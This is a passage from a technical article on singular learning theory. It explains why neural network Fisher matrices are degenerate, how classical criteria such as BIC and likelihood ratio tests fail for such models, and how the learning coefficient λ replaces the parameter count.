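The last row has many more null directions than dimensions. If two identical units have outgoing weights γ₁ and γ₂, the function stays the same as long as γ₁ + γ₂ does, which gives the one dimension. Now change the first unit's incoming weights by εγ₂e and the second's by −εγ₁e, where e is any vector. The first-order effects cancel, but the output changes by about

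½ε²γ₁γ₂(γ₁ + γ₂)φ″(z)(e·x)²

and if this network was the true one, K therefore grows as ε⁴. The Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue in this direction, yet the function is not constant along it. Counting zero eigenvalues can thus overstate the dimension of W_0.

For tanh networks, degeneracy depends on whether the network has more units than the target function needs, not on whether it has more parameters than training examples. If a network of five tanh units fits a target that needs exactly five, W_0 consists of 2⁵ × 5! = 3,840 isolated points related by swapping units and flipping signs. The Fisher matrix is invertible at each of these points, and classical theory applies near them. If the target needs only three units, the network has a redundancy at every point of W_0, and the matrix is degenerate at all of them.

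When a network is close to a redundant setting, its Fisher matrix has positive but tiny eigenvalues, which can also make the normal approximation fail at practical sample sizes. For example, if γ = 0.01, the Fisher entries for the unit's incoming weights contain the factor γ² = 0.0001.

Fukumizu wanted to choose informative training inputs using a method that needs the inverse Fisher matrix. To keep the matrix invertible, the algorithm deletes or merges nearly redundant units, with a tolerance proportional to 1/n. In one experiment, it trained a network that began with three hidden units on a target that needed one. Pruning alone cannot make the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network invertible, because every remaining unit still has its rescaling direction. One would also have to fix each unit's scale, for example by requiring its incoming weight vector to have length 1.

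Redundant settings also contain critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero. Fukumizu and Amari start from a critical point of a smaller network and split one unit into two copies, which get shares s and 1 − s of the original outgoing weight. For every s, the larger network computes the same function and the gradient is still zero, so the critical point becomes a line of critical points. If the original point was a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian, the line can contain a stretch of local minima, with saddle points on the rest. Under noisy training, the weights can drift along the flat stretch for a long time before they reach the saddles and leave, which would explain some of the plateaus in training curves.

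*Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) describes the same construction for deep networks with one extra unit. *Embedding Principle* (2021) generalises it and proves that the loss landscape of a network contains all the critical points of every narrower network. The training loss is constant along each such line, so its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue there.

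### Units that are inactive on the data

A ReLU unit outputs 0 whenever z is negative. If z is negative for every input, small changes to the incoming weights and bias leave the output at 0, and the outgoing weights multiply 0, so the network's derivatives with respect to all these parameters are 0. In the 669,706-parameter network above, one inactive unit in the first hidden layer gives 784 + 1 + 512 = 1,297 null directions.

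Unlike the redundancies in sigmoid networks, inactive units do not require an exact coincidence between weights. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, a unit with a sufficiently negative bias stays inactive under any small change to the weights. Random weights can therefore produce such a unit with positive probability. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) considers splitting a unit, such as an inactive ReLU, whose output on the training data does not respond to small changes in its incoming weights. If the smaller network is at a local minimum, every way of dividing the outgoing weight between the resulting units gives a local minimum of the larger network. These minima form a line with no saddles through which training could escape.

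With unbounded inputs, a unit may be inactive on every input in the sample but active on some in the population. Suppose that a unit has one standard normal input, incoming weight 1 and bias −5. It is active only when the input exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so it has a 98.6% chance of never being active in a sample of 50,000. If it is never active, the sample matrix I_n(w) has zero eigenvalues for this unit, while the corresponding eigenvalues of the population matrix are positive but extremely small.

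### How depth flattens the loss

Depth also affects how quickly K rises from a true parameter in directions where the function does change. Consider a chain of L layers with one weight each, so that the output is w_1w_2⋯w_L x, and suppose that x has mean square 1 and the true slope is 0. If all the weights equal t, then

K = ½t^(2L)

The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is t^(L−1)x, so every entry of the Fisher matrix is t^(2(L−1)). Along the unit vector u that points down the diagonal, where all the weights change equally,

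uᵀI(w)u = L·t^(2(L−1))

The other L − 1 eigenvalues are exactly zero at every t, because they correspond to rescalings between layers. At t = 0.1, the eigenvalue along the diagonal is 1 for one layer, 0.02 for two and 0.00000005 for five. To keep K below one millionth, a single layer's weight must be less than about 0.0014, while the weights in a five-layer network can all be as large as about 0.27.

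A deep chain has an unusually flat minimum only when the true slope is 0. If the true slope is 1 and all the weights are 1, the Fisher matrix still has L − 1 zero eigenvalues, but the remaining eigenvalue is L, and K is quadratic along its eigenvector.

Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, proves a general version. Suppose the weights w approach a true parameter in a straight line along a unit vector u, and t is now the distance to that parameter. If K is about ct^(2k) for small t, then uᵀI(w)u is about 2ck²t^(2(k−1)). This follows from expanding the log-likelihood ratio between the model and the truth in powers of t. If the first nonzero term is t^k·a(x, y), then K is about half the average square of that term, which is proportional to t^(2k). The Fisher value is about the average square of the term's derivative, kt^(k−1)·a(x, y), so it is proportional to t^(2(k−1)). When k is at least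 2, Shirodkar calls u a dead direction.

The Fisher matrix and the Hessian of K differ near such a point when k is greater than 1. The second derivative of ct^(2k) is 2k(2k − 1)ct^(2(k−1)), which has the same exponent as the Fisher value but a larger coefficient. In the two-weight model with true slope 0, the Hessian along the diagonal a = b is 1.5 times the Fisher value.

Shirodkar also calculates how the decay is divided among the layers of a wider network, under strong assumptions. The network has L square weight matrices and no biases, the inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is squared error. The activation is linear, ReLU, or a smooth function with φ(0) = 0 and a nonzero slope at 0, such as tanh but not the sigmoid. The target passes every coordinate through except the last, which is pure noise. Each weight matrix is diagonal, with every diagonal entry equal to 1 except the last, t, which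 goes to zero, so the same coordinate vanishes in every layer.

The analysis uses K-FAC, which approximates each layer's block of the Fisher matrix as a product of two smaller matrices. The input matrix averages the products of the layer's inputs, and the gradient matrix averages the products of the gradients that reach the layer from the output. K-FAC drops the blocks that couple different layers, which removes the zero eigenvalues caused by changes of basis. Each layer multiplies the signal in the dying coordinate by t on the way forward and the gradient by t on the way back. For layer ℓ, the smallest eigenvalue of the input matrix therefore scales as t^(2(ℓ−1)), and that of the gradient matrix as t^(2(L−ℓ)). Their product scales as t^(2(L−1)) in every layer, the same exponent as in the scalar chain. In a four-layer network at t = 0.1, the smallest gradient eigenvalue is of order 1 in the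 last layer and 10^(−6) in the first.

These rates describe weights set by hand rather than reached by training. In a controlled test on linear networks, Shirodkar measured an exponent of 1.96 ± 0.07, against a theoretical value of 2. During training, the errors usually shrink along with t, and Shirodkar warns that the measured gradients can then follow a clean power law with the wrong exponent.

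### Smooth activations, normalisation and transformers

Tanh, sigmoid and the other smooth activations in common use do not have the exact rescaling symmetry of ReLU. Zero outgoing weights, constant units and identical units still make the matrix degenerate, whatever the form of φ. However, the guarantee that there are no other causes may not carry over. Fukumizu's theorem covers one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Fukumizu and Amari extend their description of equivalent weights to other odd or even activations that satisfy a technical condition, again for one hidden layer.

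Watanabe's theorems assume that K is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near each point. This is normally true for smooth activations such as tanh. Murfet and colleagues show that it can fail for ReLU, with an example in which K has two continuous derivatives but not three. The proof that ReLU networks are singular does not require K to be analytic.

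Normalisation layers add symmetries of their own. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each unit's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive constant then has no effect, so the weight vector itself is a null direction, as is any bias added before the normalisation. If a learned scale and shift follow and feed a ReLU, the unit also has the usual rescaling direction between these two parameters and its outgoing weights. (In practice a small constant in the denominator makes the scaling symmetry very slightly inexact.)

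A softmax output adds more null directions. Adding the same amount to every class score does not change the probabilities, so the last layer has one null direction in its biases and one in the weights from each input unit. A last layer with 512 input units therefore has 513 such directions.

Most transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so counteract the flattening caused by depth. In a scalar chain where each layer multiplies its input by 1 + w_j instead of w_j, setting every weight to zero gives a slope of 1. Every entry of the Fisher matrix is then 1 at any depth, so L − 1 eigenvalues are still zero, but the remaining one is L. For residual networks, Shirodkar therefore replaces the number of remaining layers in the gradient exponent with the length of the shortest path to the output.

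In a transformer with smooth activations, most of the exact symmetries come from attention. Each head multiplies its query and key matrices together, and its value and output matrices together, with no nonlinearity between the matrices in each pair. Each product contributes r² null directions, where r is the width of the head. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads of width 64, so it has 2 × 144 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 of these null directions, or about 1% of its 124 million parameters.

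Many newer models have fewer query–key directions, because they rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. M must then commute with all the rotations. If each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, this reduces the number of directions from r² to r, or from 4,096 to 64 per head. If far more than 1% of a trained transformer's Fisher eigenvalues are close to zero, these symmetries cannot be the main reason. The main reason must then be either the weights that training found, which may include redundant units and low-rank matrices, or the data.

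## What goes wrong when the classical formulas are applied anyway?

Software will calculate AIC, BIC and chi-square cut-offs for a neural network without warning. Formulas that need the inverse of the Fisher information matrix also give an answer once the user adds a small number to the diagonal of the original matrix. The size and direction of the resulting errors depend on the task.

### Testing whether a hidden unit is needed

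Suppose that y is pure noise with variance 1, whatever x is, and that an analyst fits y = a·tanh(bx) plus unit Gaussian noise to find out whether a hidden unit helps. For a fixed b, this is linear regression on the single input tanh(bx). The likelihood ratio statistic for a = 0 is then Z(b)², where

Z(b) = Σ_i y_i tanh(bx_i) / √(Σ_i tanh²(bx_i))

Z(b) is a standard normal variable for each b, so its square is chi-square with one degree of freedom, as Wilks' theorem requires. But the analyst also chooses b, and the statistic becomes

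W = max_b Z(b)²

which is the highest point of a random curve. When a = 0, every b gives the same distribution, so more data do not help to locate b. *Admissibility of the likelihood ratio test when a nuisance parameter is present* (1996) concerns tests of this type, for which the usual chi-square limit does not hold.

If tanh were the identity function, Z(b)² would be the same for every b, and W would have one degree of freedom, as in the two-weight model. With tanh, a very small b gives a straight line and a very large b gives a step at zero. For standard normal inputs, these two shapes have a correlation of about 0.80, so each can fit some noise that the other can't. Choosing the better of the two raises the average of W from 1 to 1.38. Trying every other b raises it only a little more, so the average matches neither one degree of freedom, which would give 1, nor two, which would give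 2.

The largest of m independent squared standard normals is about 2 log m when m is large, so W grows with the number of nearly uncorrelated shapes that the model can produce. A sine unit, a·sin(bx), is an extreme case. Watanabe notes that its maximum-likelihood estimate never exists if the weights are unbounded. Raising the frequency b can bring the curve arbitrarily close to all n points, provided that |a| exceeds every |y_i| and the inputs have no exact rational relations. W then approaches the sum of the y_i², which is about 1,000 for 1,000 examples, far above the 5% cut-off of 5.99 for two parameters.

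John Hartigan found the first divergence of this kind in 1985, in a mixture that draws from N(0, 1) with probability 1 − p and from N(t, 1) with probability p. If the true value of p is 0, then t plays the same role as b above. According to Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, Hartigan showed that a quadratic approximation to W tends to infinity and conjectured that it grows like log log n. Later authors proved this for W itself, finishing in 2004. The growth rate is log log n because values of t that are 3 apart give nearly uncorrelated shapes, and the range of t for which n observations carry useful information has a width of order √(log n). Twice the logarithm of that width is log log n.

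Growth this slow is hard to notice, since log log n is 2.6 for a million observations and 3.3 for a trillion. Statisticians who simulated a related mixture in the 1970s and 1980s proposed chi-square distributions with various degrees of freedom. In 1988, one team reported that two degrees of freedom fitted well for samples below 1,000.

*Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 2003) extended Hartigan's argument to networks with one input and one hidden layer of tanh units. The units have biases, so a steep unit can make a step at any position. If one step is active on a fraction q of the inputs, and another on a smaller fraction q′ within that region, their correlation is √(q′/q). Steps that cover 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% of the inputs thus have pairwise correlations of 0.1 or less, and the sequence can continue indefinitely towards the edge of the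 input distribution. W therefore exceeds any fixed bound as n grows, even if the network has only one more hidden unit than the target needs.

Two surplus units can together form a bump on any interval. Fukumizu divides a bounded stretch of the input range into n^γ intervals. This stretch holds half of the inputs if the noise is Gaussian, and γ is below 1/11 so that a normal approximation stays accurate. Bumps on different intervals are uncorrelated, so the largest squared fit is about 2γ log n. Fukumizu proves that W is at least a constant times log n with a probability that does not go to zero.

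These results require unbounded weights, because the steps must become arbitrarily steep. Rynkiewicz (2010), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, bounds all the weights and keeps each unit's incoming and outgoing weights away from zero. W then converges to the maximum of a squared Gaussian process, so a cut-off exists, but it depends on the true network and the input distribution. W can still diverge when parameters are bounded, as Zhang and Volgushev (2025) show in *On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test*. They study normal mixtures with any number of components whose means lie in a bounded range. When they test a fully specified mixture against all the others, W converges if the true mixture has finitely many components and diverges otherwise. In the divergent case, they find for every K a smaller family of mixtures whose likelihood ratio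 has K degrees of freedom.

A test introduced in 2020 avoids the need for a limiting distribution. The analyst fits the large model on one part of the data, then compares its likelihood on the rest with that of the best null model. Under the null hypothesis, the likelihood ratio averages at most 1, so it exceeds 20 in at most 5% of samples. This holds for any model and any sample size. Shi and Drton prove that in Hartigan's mixture the test can detect departures from the null as small as the ordinary test can, up to a constant factor. Researchers had expected it to lose much of its power, and simulations had suggested that it can be very conservative.

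### Choosing a network with BIC

Consider an image classifier with 100 million weights, 1,000 classes and 1 million training examples. The BIC penalty (d/2) log n is 691 million nats (units of natural logarithm), or 691 per example. Guessing uniformly among the 1,000 classes gives a loss of log 1,000 = 6.9 nats per example, so even a perfect classifier can improve on guessing by at most 6.9. With this many examples and classes, an analyst who followed BIC would therefore choose uniform guessing, which has no parameters, over any network with more than 1 million weights. AIC would also lead the analyst to choose guessing over the 100-million-weight network, because its penalty is d/n = 100 nats per example.

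Murfet and colleagues call this argument against large networks a serious mathematical error, because BIC relies on the Laplace approximation. In a singular model, the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2 as the multiplier of log n. For the perfect classifier to beat guessing on this corrected criterion, λ would have to be below 500,000, or 1% of d/2. The exact symmetries of attention account for only about 1% of the parameters in GPT-2 small, so on their own they would lower λ only to about 99% of d/2.

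BIC has another problem at this scale besides degeneracy. Schwarz dropped the terms of the free energy that do not grow with n, but these include a contribution from every parameter. With 100 parameters per training example, their sum can far exceed the 6.9 nats per example at stake, even in a regular model.

Adding a 512-unit layer to a network of the same width adds 262,656 parameters. With 50,000 examples, this raises the BIC penalty by 1.4 million nats, or 28 per example. However, *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) proves that the free energy of a deep ReLU network stays bounded when the network has more layers than the target needs. BIC can therefore impose a very large penalty for layers that may add little to the free energy.

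BIC can still select the right model for small networks and large samples. Under Rynkiewicz's conditions, the likelihood gain from extra hidden units stays bounded while the penalty grows with log n, so the probability of choosing the true number of units tends to 1.

### Why Bayesian and point predictions separate

In a regular model, the posterior is a narrow normal distribution around ŵ with a width of about 1/√n. Averaging over it changes the prediction by about 1/n, and the prior moves the posterior mode by about the same amount. Both changes are small compared with the error in ŵ, which is about 1/√n, so Bayesian prediction, the posterior mode and maximum likelihood all have a generalisation error of d/(2n) to leading order.

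In a singular model, the posterior does not narrow in every direction. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that happen to fit the noise best, while the Bayesian average includes many other parameters that fit almost as well. In the tanh example with true function zero, the maximum-likelihood prediction has an average error of E[W]/(2n), which is at least 0.69/n if b can be large enough to make a step. *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (Yamada and Watanabe, 2011) gives the Bayesian error for models in which K lies between two constant multiples of a sum of g squared products of weights, with no weight shared between products. The error is g/(2n), the same as for a regular model with g parameters. For a·tanh(bx) with bounded weights, the only term is (ab)², so the Bayesian error is 0.5/n.

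The gap can be much larger. The sine unit that fits 1,000 noise values almost exactly needs |a| of about 3.4, and its error on new data is about a²/4, or nearly 3 nats, while predicting zero would have no error. Yamada and Watanabe state that under maximum likelihood, singular models have far smaller training error and far larger generalisation error than regular ones. Hagiwara (2002), in *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression*, reaches the same conclusion for least-squares fits of networks with more units than they need to represent the target. Degeneracy lowers the error of Bayesian prediction but can raise the error of a network trained to the lowest training loss, so it does not by itself explain why trained networks generalise.

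Murfet and colleagues compared these kinds of prediction on small networks with three standard normal inputs and three outputs. Each network began with one or five hidden layers, each with five ReLUs, followed by two 3-by-3 weight matrices with either a ReLU or nothing between them. The true function came from the same architecture with random weights, so the problem was realisable.

They first trained every weight by full-batch gradient descent to approximate the posterior mode. They then froze the early layers and approximated the posterior over the last 18 weights, or only the last nine. They did this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior, and with the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse Hessian of the negative log posterior. They averaged the error over 30 training sets for each n and fitted a line to error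 against 1/n. The table gives the slopes, so lower is better.

| Early hidden layers | Between last two matrices | Posterior mode | MCMC, 18 weights | MCMC, 9 weights | Laplace, 9 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 10.7 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 2,155 |
| 1 | ReLU | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1,121 |
| 5 | nothing | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2,039 |
| 5 | ReLU | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1,416 |

MCMC had a lower slope than the posterior mode in all four networks, by 9% to 58% when it sampled all 18 weights. In the first network, sampling all 18 weights did clearly worse than sampling nine, although it should come closer to full Bayesian prediction. Murfet and colleagues suggest that the sampler may have had trouble with the singular posterior. Laplace predictions had errors at least ten times those of the other methods, and with 18 weights their fitted slope was infinite in every network.

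The two-weight model shows one way the Laplace approximation fails. Let the true slope be 1 and give both weights standard normal priors. The posterior then has a mode close to (1, 1), where the Laplace approximation has a variance of about ½ along the direction (1, −1), however large n is. A step of length t in that direction changes the product ab from 1 to 1 − t²/2. The average predicted slope therefore stays near 0.75 as n grows. The exact posterior follows the hyperbola ab = 1 instead of its tangent, and its average predicted slope tends to 1.

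Degeneracy cannot explain the poor results with nine weights. Once the earlier layers are frozen, the output is linear in the last weight matrix, so with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior the posterior over that matrix is exactly normal. A correctly calculated Laplace approximation should then nearly match MCMC, and Murfet and colleagues expected this case to be sound. The large discrepancy points to a numerical or coding problem, which may have affected the 18-weight results too. The comparison between MCMC and the posterior mode is better evidence.

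Murfet and colleagues repeated the experiment with true functions that the network could not represent exactly. With five early hidden layers, a straight line in 1/n explained less than 30% of the variation in error for every method, so those runs provide little evidence about the slopes.

### Flatness depends on the tolerance

Many researchers have proposed that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In regular models, the term ½ log det I in the free energy supports this idea, because lower curvature gives lower free energy. But the determinant is zero at every minimum where I has a zero eigenvalue, so it cannot rank these minima.

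Murfet and colleagues explain why by measuring the volume of parameters near a minimum with K below a tolerance t. Suppose that K = Σ c_i w_i² over d′ directions and is constant in the other d − d′. The volume is then proportional to t^(d′/2)/√(c_1⋯c_d′). Dividing by the standard volume t^(d/2) and taking minus the logarithm gives a measure of sharpness:

½(d − d′) log t + ½ Σ log c_i

If d′ = d, the tolerance drops out and only the curvatures are left. Otherwise the answer depends on t.

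For example, a model with ten weights might have two minima, A and B. At A, all ten curvatures c_i are 1, so the sharpness is 0 at any tolerance. At B, five curvatures are 10,000 and five directions are completely flat, so the sharpness is 2.5 log(10,000t). This is 11.5 at t = 0.01, which makes B sharper than A, but −11.5 at t = 0.000001, which makes B flatter. With n examples, we can detect differences in K of about 1/n, so the ranking reverses at around 10,000 examples. When t is small enough, the minimum with more flat directions is flatter, however large or small the nonzero curvatures are.

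An older objection to flatness is that rescaling the weights can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. In the two-weight model, moving along the hyperbola ab = 1 from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) raises the nonzero Hessian eigenvalue from 2 to about 10,000. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling at every hidden unit. Correcting for the scale of each unit removes this problem, but the resulting measure can still depend on the tolerance if other flat directions remain.

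### What damping does

Several standard tools invert the Fisher information matrix I or the Hessian H. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by I⁻¹ so that each step accounts for how fast the predictions change. Influence functions use H⁻¹ to estimate how removing a training example would change a trained model. Laplace methods use either inverse to put error bars on predictions. In practice, engineers usually damp the matrix by adding a small positive ε to every eigenvalue before inverting it.

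Damping works well for eigenvalues that are exactly zero. The output gradient has no component along a null direction, so the large factor 1/ε multiplies zero and does not affect first-order predictions or error bars.

Small positive eigenvalues cause more trouble. A direction with eigenvalue μ has weight μ/(μ + ε), which is close to 1 when μ is much larger than ε and close to 0 when μ is much smaller. The sum of these weights is an effective number of parameters. If a matrix has ten eigenvalues of 1, a thousand of 10⁻⁴ and a million of 10⁻⁸, the effective number is about 21 for ε = 10⁻², 610 for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10,900 for ε = 10⁻⁶. When the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, the choice of ε largely determines the result.

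Damping can also cancel the benefit of the natural gradient. In the two-weight model with true slope 0 and both weights equal to t, a full undamped natural-gradient step using the pseudoinverse halves t. With t = 0.01 and damping ε = 0.01, the step reduces t by only about 1%, so the optimiser slows down near the singular point, much as ordinary gradient descent does.

In the Laplace approximation, damping is equivalent to a normal prior with variance 1/(nε) on each weight. If the user holds that prior, ε is no longer arbitrary. But the approximation can still be wrong, as in the two-weight calculation above, where the prior had variance 1 and the predicted slope stayed at 0.75.

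Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse by using the posterior directly. Suppose that training example i counts 1 + δ times in the likelihood instead of once. Differentiating the posterior average of any quantity h(w), such as the loss on a test example, shows that for small δ it changes by

δ · Cov(h(w), log p(y_i|x_i, w))

where the covariance is over the posterior. In a regular model, this covariance is approximately ∇hᵀI⁻¹∇log p(y_i|x_i, w)/n, which is the classical formula. In a singular model, the covariance usually still exists although I⁻¹ does not. One can estimate it from posterior samples, for example with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to minibatch gradient steps. The estimate is only as good as the sampler's coverage of the posterior, and it describes an average over many weight settings instead of the one network that training produced.

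## What takes the place of the parameter count in a singular model?

In a regular model, the share of prior probability on parameters that n examples can barely distinguish from the truth shrinks as n^(−d/2), and the BIC penalty of (d/2) log n reflects this rate. In a singular model, the share also shrinks as a power of n, n^(−λ), but usually more slowly. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe and others have developed since the late 1990s, replaces the d/2 of classical theory with λ, called the learning coefficient.

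### The volume of nearly optimal parameters

Let v(ε) be the share of the prior φ that lies on parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. If K is analytic and φ is smooth and positive, then as ε goes to zero

v(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity m is a whole number from 1 to d. Lau and colleagues read λ as a number of bits. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the share by 2^(−λ), so specifying a good enough parameter takes λ more bits.

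For a quadratic bowl, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvatures affect only the constant c. If K is quadratic in d′ directions and exactly constant in the rest, λ = d′/2.

A loss can also rise more slowly than a quadratic. Take K = w₁²w₂⁴ with a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. For a given w₂, the condition K ≤ ε requires |w₁| ≤ √ε/w₂², which is no restriction at all once |w₂| is below ε^(1/4). Averaging over w₂ gives

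v(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2)

so λ = ¼ and m = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁸, about 2% of the square qualifies. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², less than one part in 100 million does.

In the two-weight model with true slope 0, K = ½a²b². The same calculation, with s = √(2ε), gives a share of s(1 + log(1/s)), so λ = ½ and m = 2, while d/2 = 1. The logarithm comes from the shape of the low-loss region, which has arms along the two axes, each narrowing with distance from the origin. At distance a from the origin, an arm's width is proportional to s/a, so the stretch from 0.01 to 0.02 has the same area as the stretch from 0.1 to 0.2.

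With true slope 1, the low-loss region is a strip around the hyperbola ab = 1. The loss curves upward across the strip and is flat along the hyperbola, so λ = ½ again, with m = 1. Unlike the rank of the Fisher matrix, the learning coefficient therefore matches that of the one-slope model y = cx in both cases.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ and m unchanged. Such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive constants, which can alter c but not the exponents. In the two-weight model with true slope 1, for example, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), although the curvatures there are very different. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) uses the same argument to show that λ does not depend on the prior, provided the prior is positive at the true parameters.

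### From the zeta function to a formula for λ

Direct calculation of v(ε) is rarely possible. Watanabe's method starts instead from a function of a complex number z, the zeta function of the model:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

The integral is finite when z is positive. When z is negative, K^z is infinite on W_0, and the integral converges only if the region near W_0 is small enough to compensate. If v(ε) ≈ cε^λ, that region contributes a multiple of the integral of ε^(z+λ−1) from zero upwards, which grows like 1/(z + λ) as z approaches −λ. Watanabe extends ζ to the rest of the complex plane, where its only singularities are poles at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is at −λ and has order m.

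Algebraic geometers had studied λ as the real log canonical threshold, the value of c at which the integral of K^(−c) stops being finite. Most of their results concern complex variables, and Aoyagi notes that the complex threshold never exceeds 1, while the real one can.

The zeta function is easy to compute when K is a product of even powers. In one dimension, if K = w^(2k) and the prior density is proportional to |w|^h, then

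∫₀¹ w^(2kz+h) dw = 1/(2kz + h + 1)

which has a pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). With several variables the integral is a product of such factors. The largest pole comes from the smallest ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and when several variables tie for the smallest ratio, their factors multiply and raise the order of the pole. For the two-weight model with true slope 0,

ζ(z) = 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)²

and the double pole at −½ gives λ = ½ and m = 2 at once.

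Most losses are not products, and for these Watanabe uses a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities. Near W_0, some change of variables w = g(u) turns any analytic K into a product. It may take several overlapping patches, each with its own coordinates u, and on each patch

K(g(u)) = u_1^(2k_1) · u_2^(2k_2) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

φ(w) dw = b(u) |u_1^(h_1) · u_2^(h_2) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| du

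with b(u) positive. The exponents k_j record how fast K vanishes. If the prior is positive, the exponents h_j come from the Jacobian of g and record how much the change of variables compresses volume. Then

λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

over all patches and all j with k_j above zero, and m is the largest number of variables that tie for this minimum on any one patch.

For the bowl K = w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ gives K = u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor in brackets stays between positive constants on a bounded patch, so it has no effect on λ. The factor u₁² gives k = 1 and the area element |u₁| du₁du₂ gives h = 1, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A second patch with the roles of w₁ and w₂ exchanged gives the same ratio. In d dimensions the Jacobian is |u₁|^(d−1), so the ratio is d/2, the classical value.

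Watanabe also resolves a harder example with three weights:

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

This loss arises, up to constant factors, when the data are pure noise and the network has one hidden unit with activation z + z² and a direct connection of weight c from input to output. The network's output is a(bx + b²x²) + cx, which is zero for every x when the coefficients of x and x², ab + c and ab², are both zero.

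One patch keeps a and b and replaces c by a variable t, with c = ab(bt − 1). Then ab + c = ab²t, and K = a²b⁴(1 + t²). Since ∂c/∂t = ab², the volume element gains a factor |ab²|. The ratio for a is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the ratio for b is (2 + 1)/4 = ¾. Three more patches cover the remaining parameters near the origin, with smallest ratios of 1, 1 and ¾. Hence λ = ¾ and m = 1, whereas d/2 = 3/2.

We can check this answer more quickly by replacing c with s = ab + c, which leaves volumes unchanged and turns K into s² + a²b⁴. When K is a sum of terms in separate variables, the integral of e^(−nK) factorises, so the learning coefficients add. The term s² contributes ½, and a²b⁴ contributes the ¼ found above for w₁²w₂⁴.

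Such calculations are feasible by hand only for small models, although general formulas exist for some layered networks.

### Flatness along a line does not determine λ

For a chain of L weights with true slope 0, K = ½(w₁w₂⋯w_L)². The zeta function of the chain is 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)^L, so λ = ½ at every depth and m = L. This λ cannot be found from the diagonal alone, where all the weights equal t and K = ½t^(2L). A model with a single weight and that same K has λ = 1/(2L), or 0.1 for L = 5.

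The diagonal is unrepresentative because it is only one line through an L-dimensional cube. At most parameters with low loss, a single weight is close to zero and the others are not, so K is quadratic in the small weight. Depth still increases the volume of low-loss parameters, but through the logarithm. With weights uniform between −1 and 1, the share of parameters with K below 5 × 10⁻⁷ is 0.1% for one weight, 0.8% for two and 18% for five.

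The order of vanishing does give an upper bound on λ. The substitution used for the bowl shows that λ is at most d divided by the lowest degree in the Taylor series of K around a true parameter. For the chain, this bound is L/(2L) = ½, which is exact. For w₁²w₂⁴, the bound is 2/6, which is above the true value of ¼.

### The free energy and the generalisation error

Watanabe's first main theorem gives the free energy of a singular model. For any w_0 in W_0,

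F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The λ log n term follows from the volume law. If the training loss equalled its average, F_n would be nL_n(w_0) minus the logarithm of

∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

Only parameters with K of order 1/n contribute much to this integral, and inserting the volume law gives a constant times n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1).

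The real training loss is noisy, and the harder part of the proof shows that the noise affects only the remainder. In the resolved coordinates, with u^k short for u_1^(k_1)⋯u_d^(k_d),

n[L_n(w) − L_n(w_0)] = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u)

where ξ_n is a random function that approaches a Gaussian process. The noise is therefore of size √(nK). Where nK is about 1, which is the region that matters, the noise is also about 1, so it cannot change a term that grows with n.

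The formula uses L_n(w_0), the training loss at the true parameter, rather than the loss at the best fit ŵ, because these losses can differ much more in a singular model than in a regular one.

The second theorem concerns prediction. When a Bayesian averages over the whole posterior, the expected generalisation error is

λ/n + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) stands for terms that shrink faster than 1/n. This matches the free energy, whose λ log n term rises by about λ/n with each new example. Levine notes that in a regular model both theorems reduce to the classical results, with λ = d/2 and m = 1.

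For the two-weight model with true slope 0 and n = 1,000, λ log n is 3.5 and log log n is 1.9, so the penalty is about 1.5 plus a constant, compared with 6.9 for the classical (d/2) log n. The log log n term also suggests a correction of −(m − 1)/(n log n) to the generalisation error, which here reduces the leading term of 0.5/n by 29%. Because log n grows slowly, the correction is still 14% of the leading term at a million examples.

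Drton and Plummer fitted a three-parameter mixture to data from a single normal distribution, a case for which theory gives λ = ¾. Twice the free energy should then rise by 1.5 for each unit increase in log n, and they measured a rise of 1.62.

### Conditions

The theorems need no invertible matrix and no unique best parameter, but they do have conditions:

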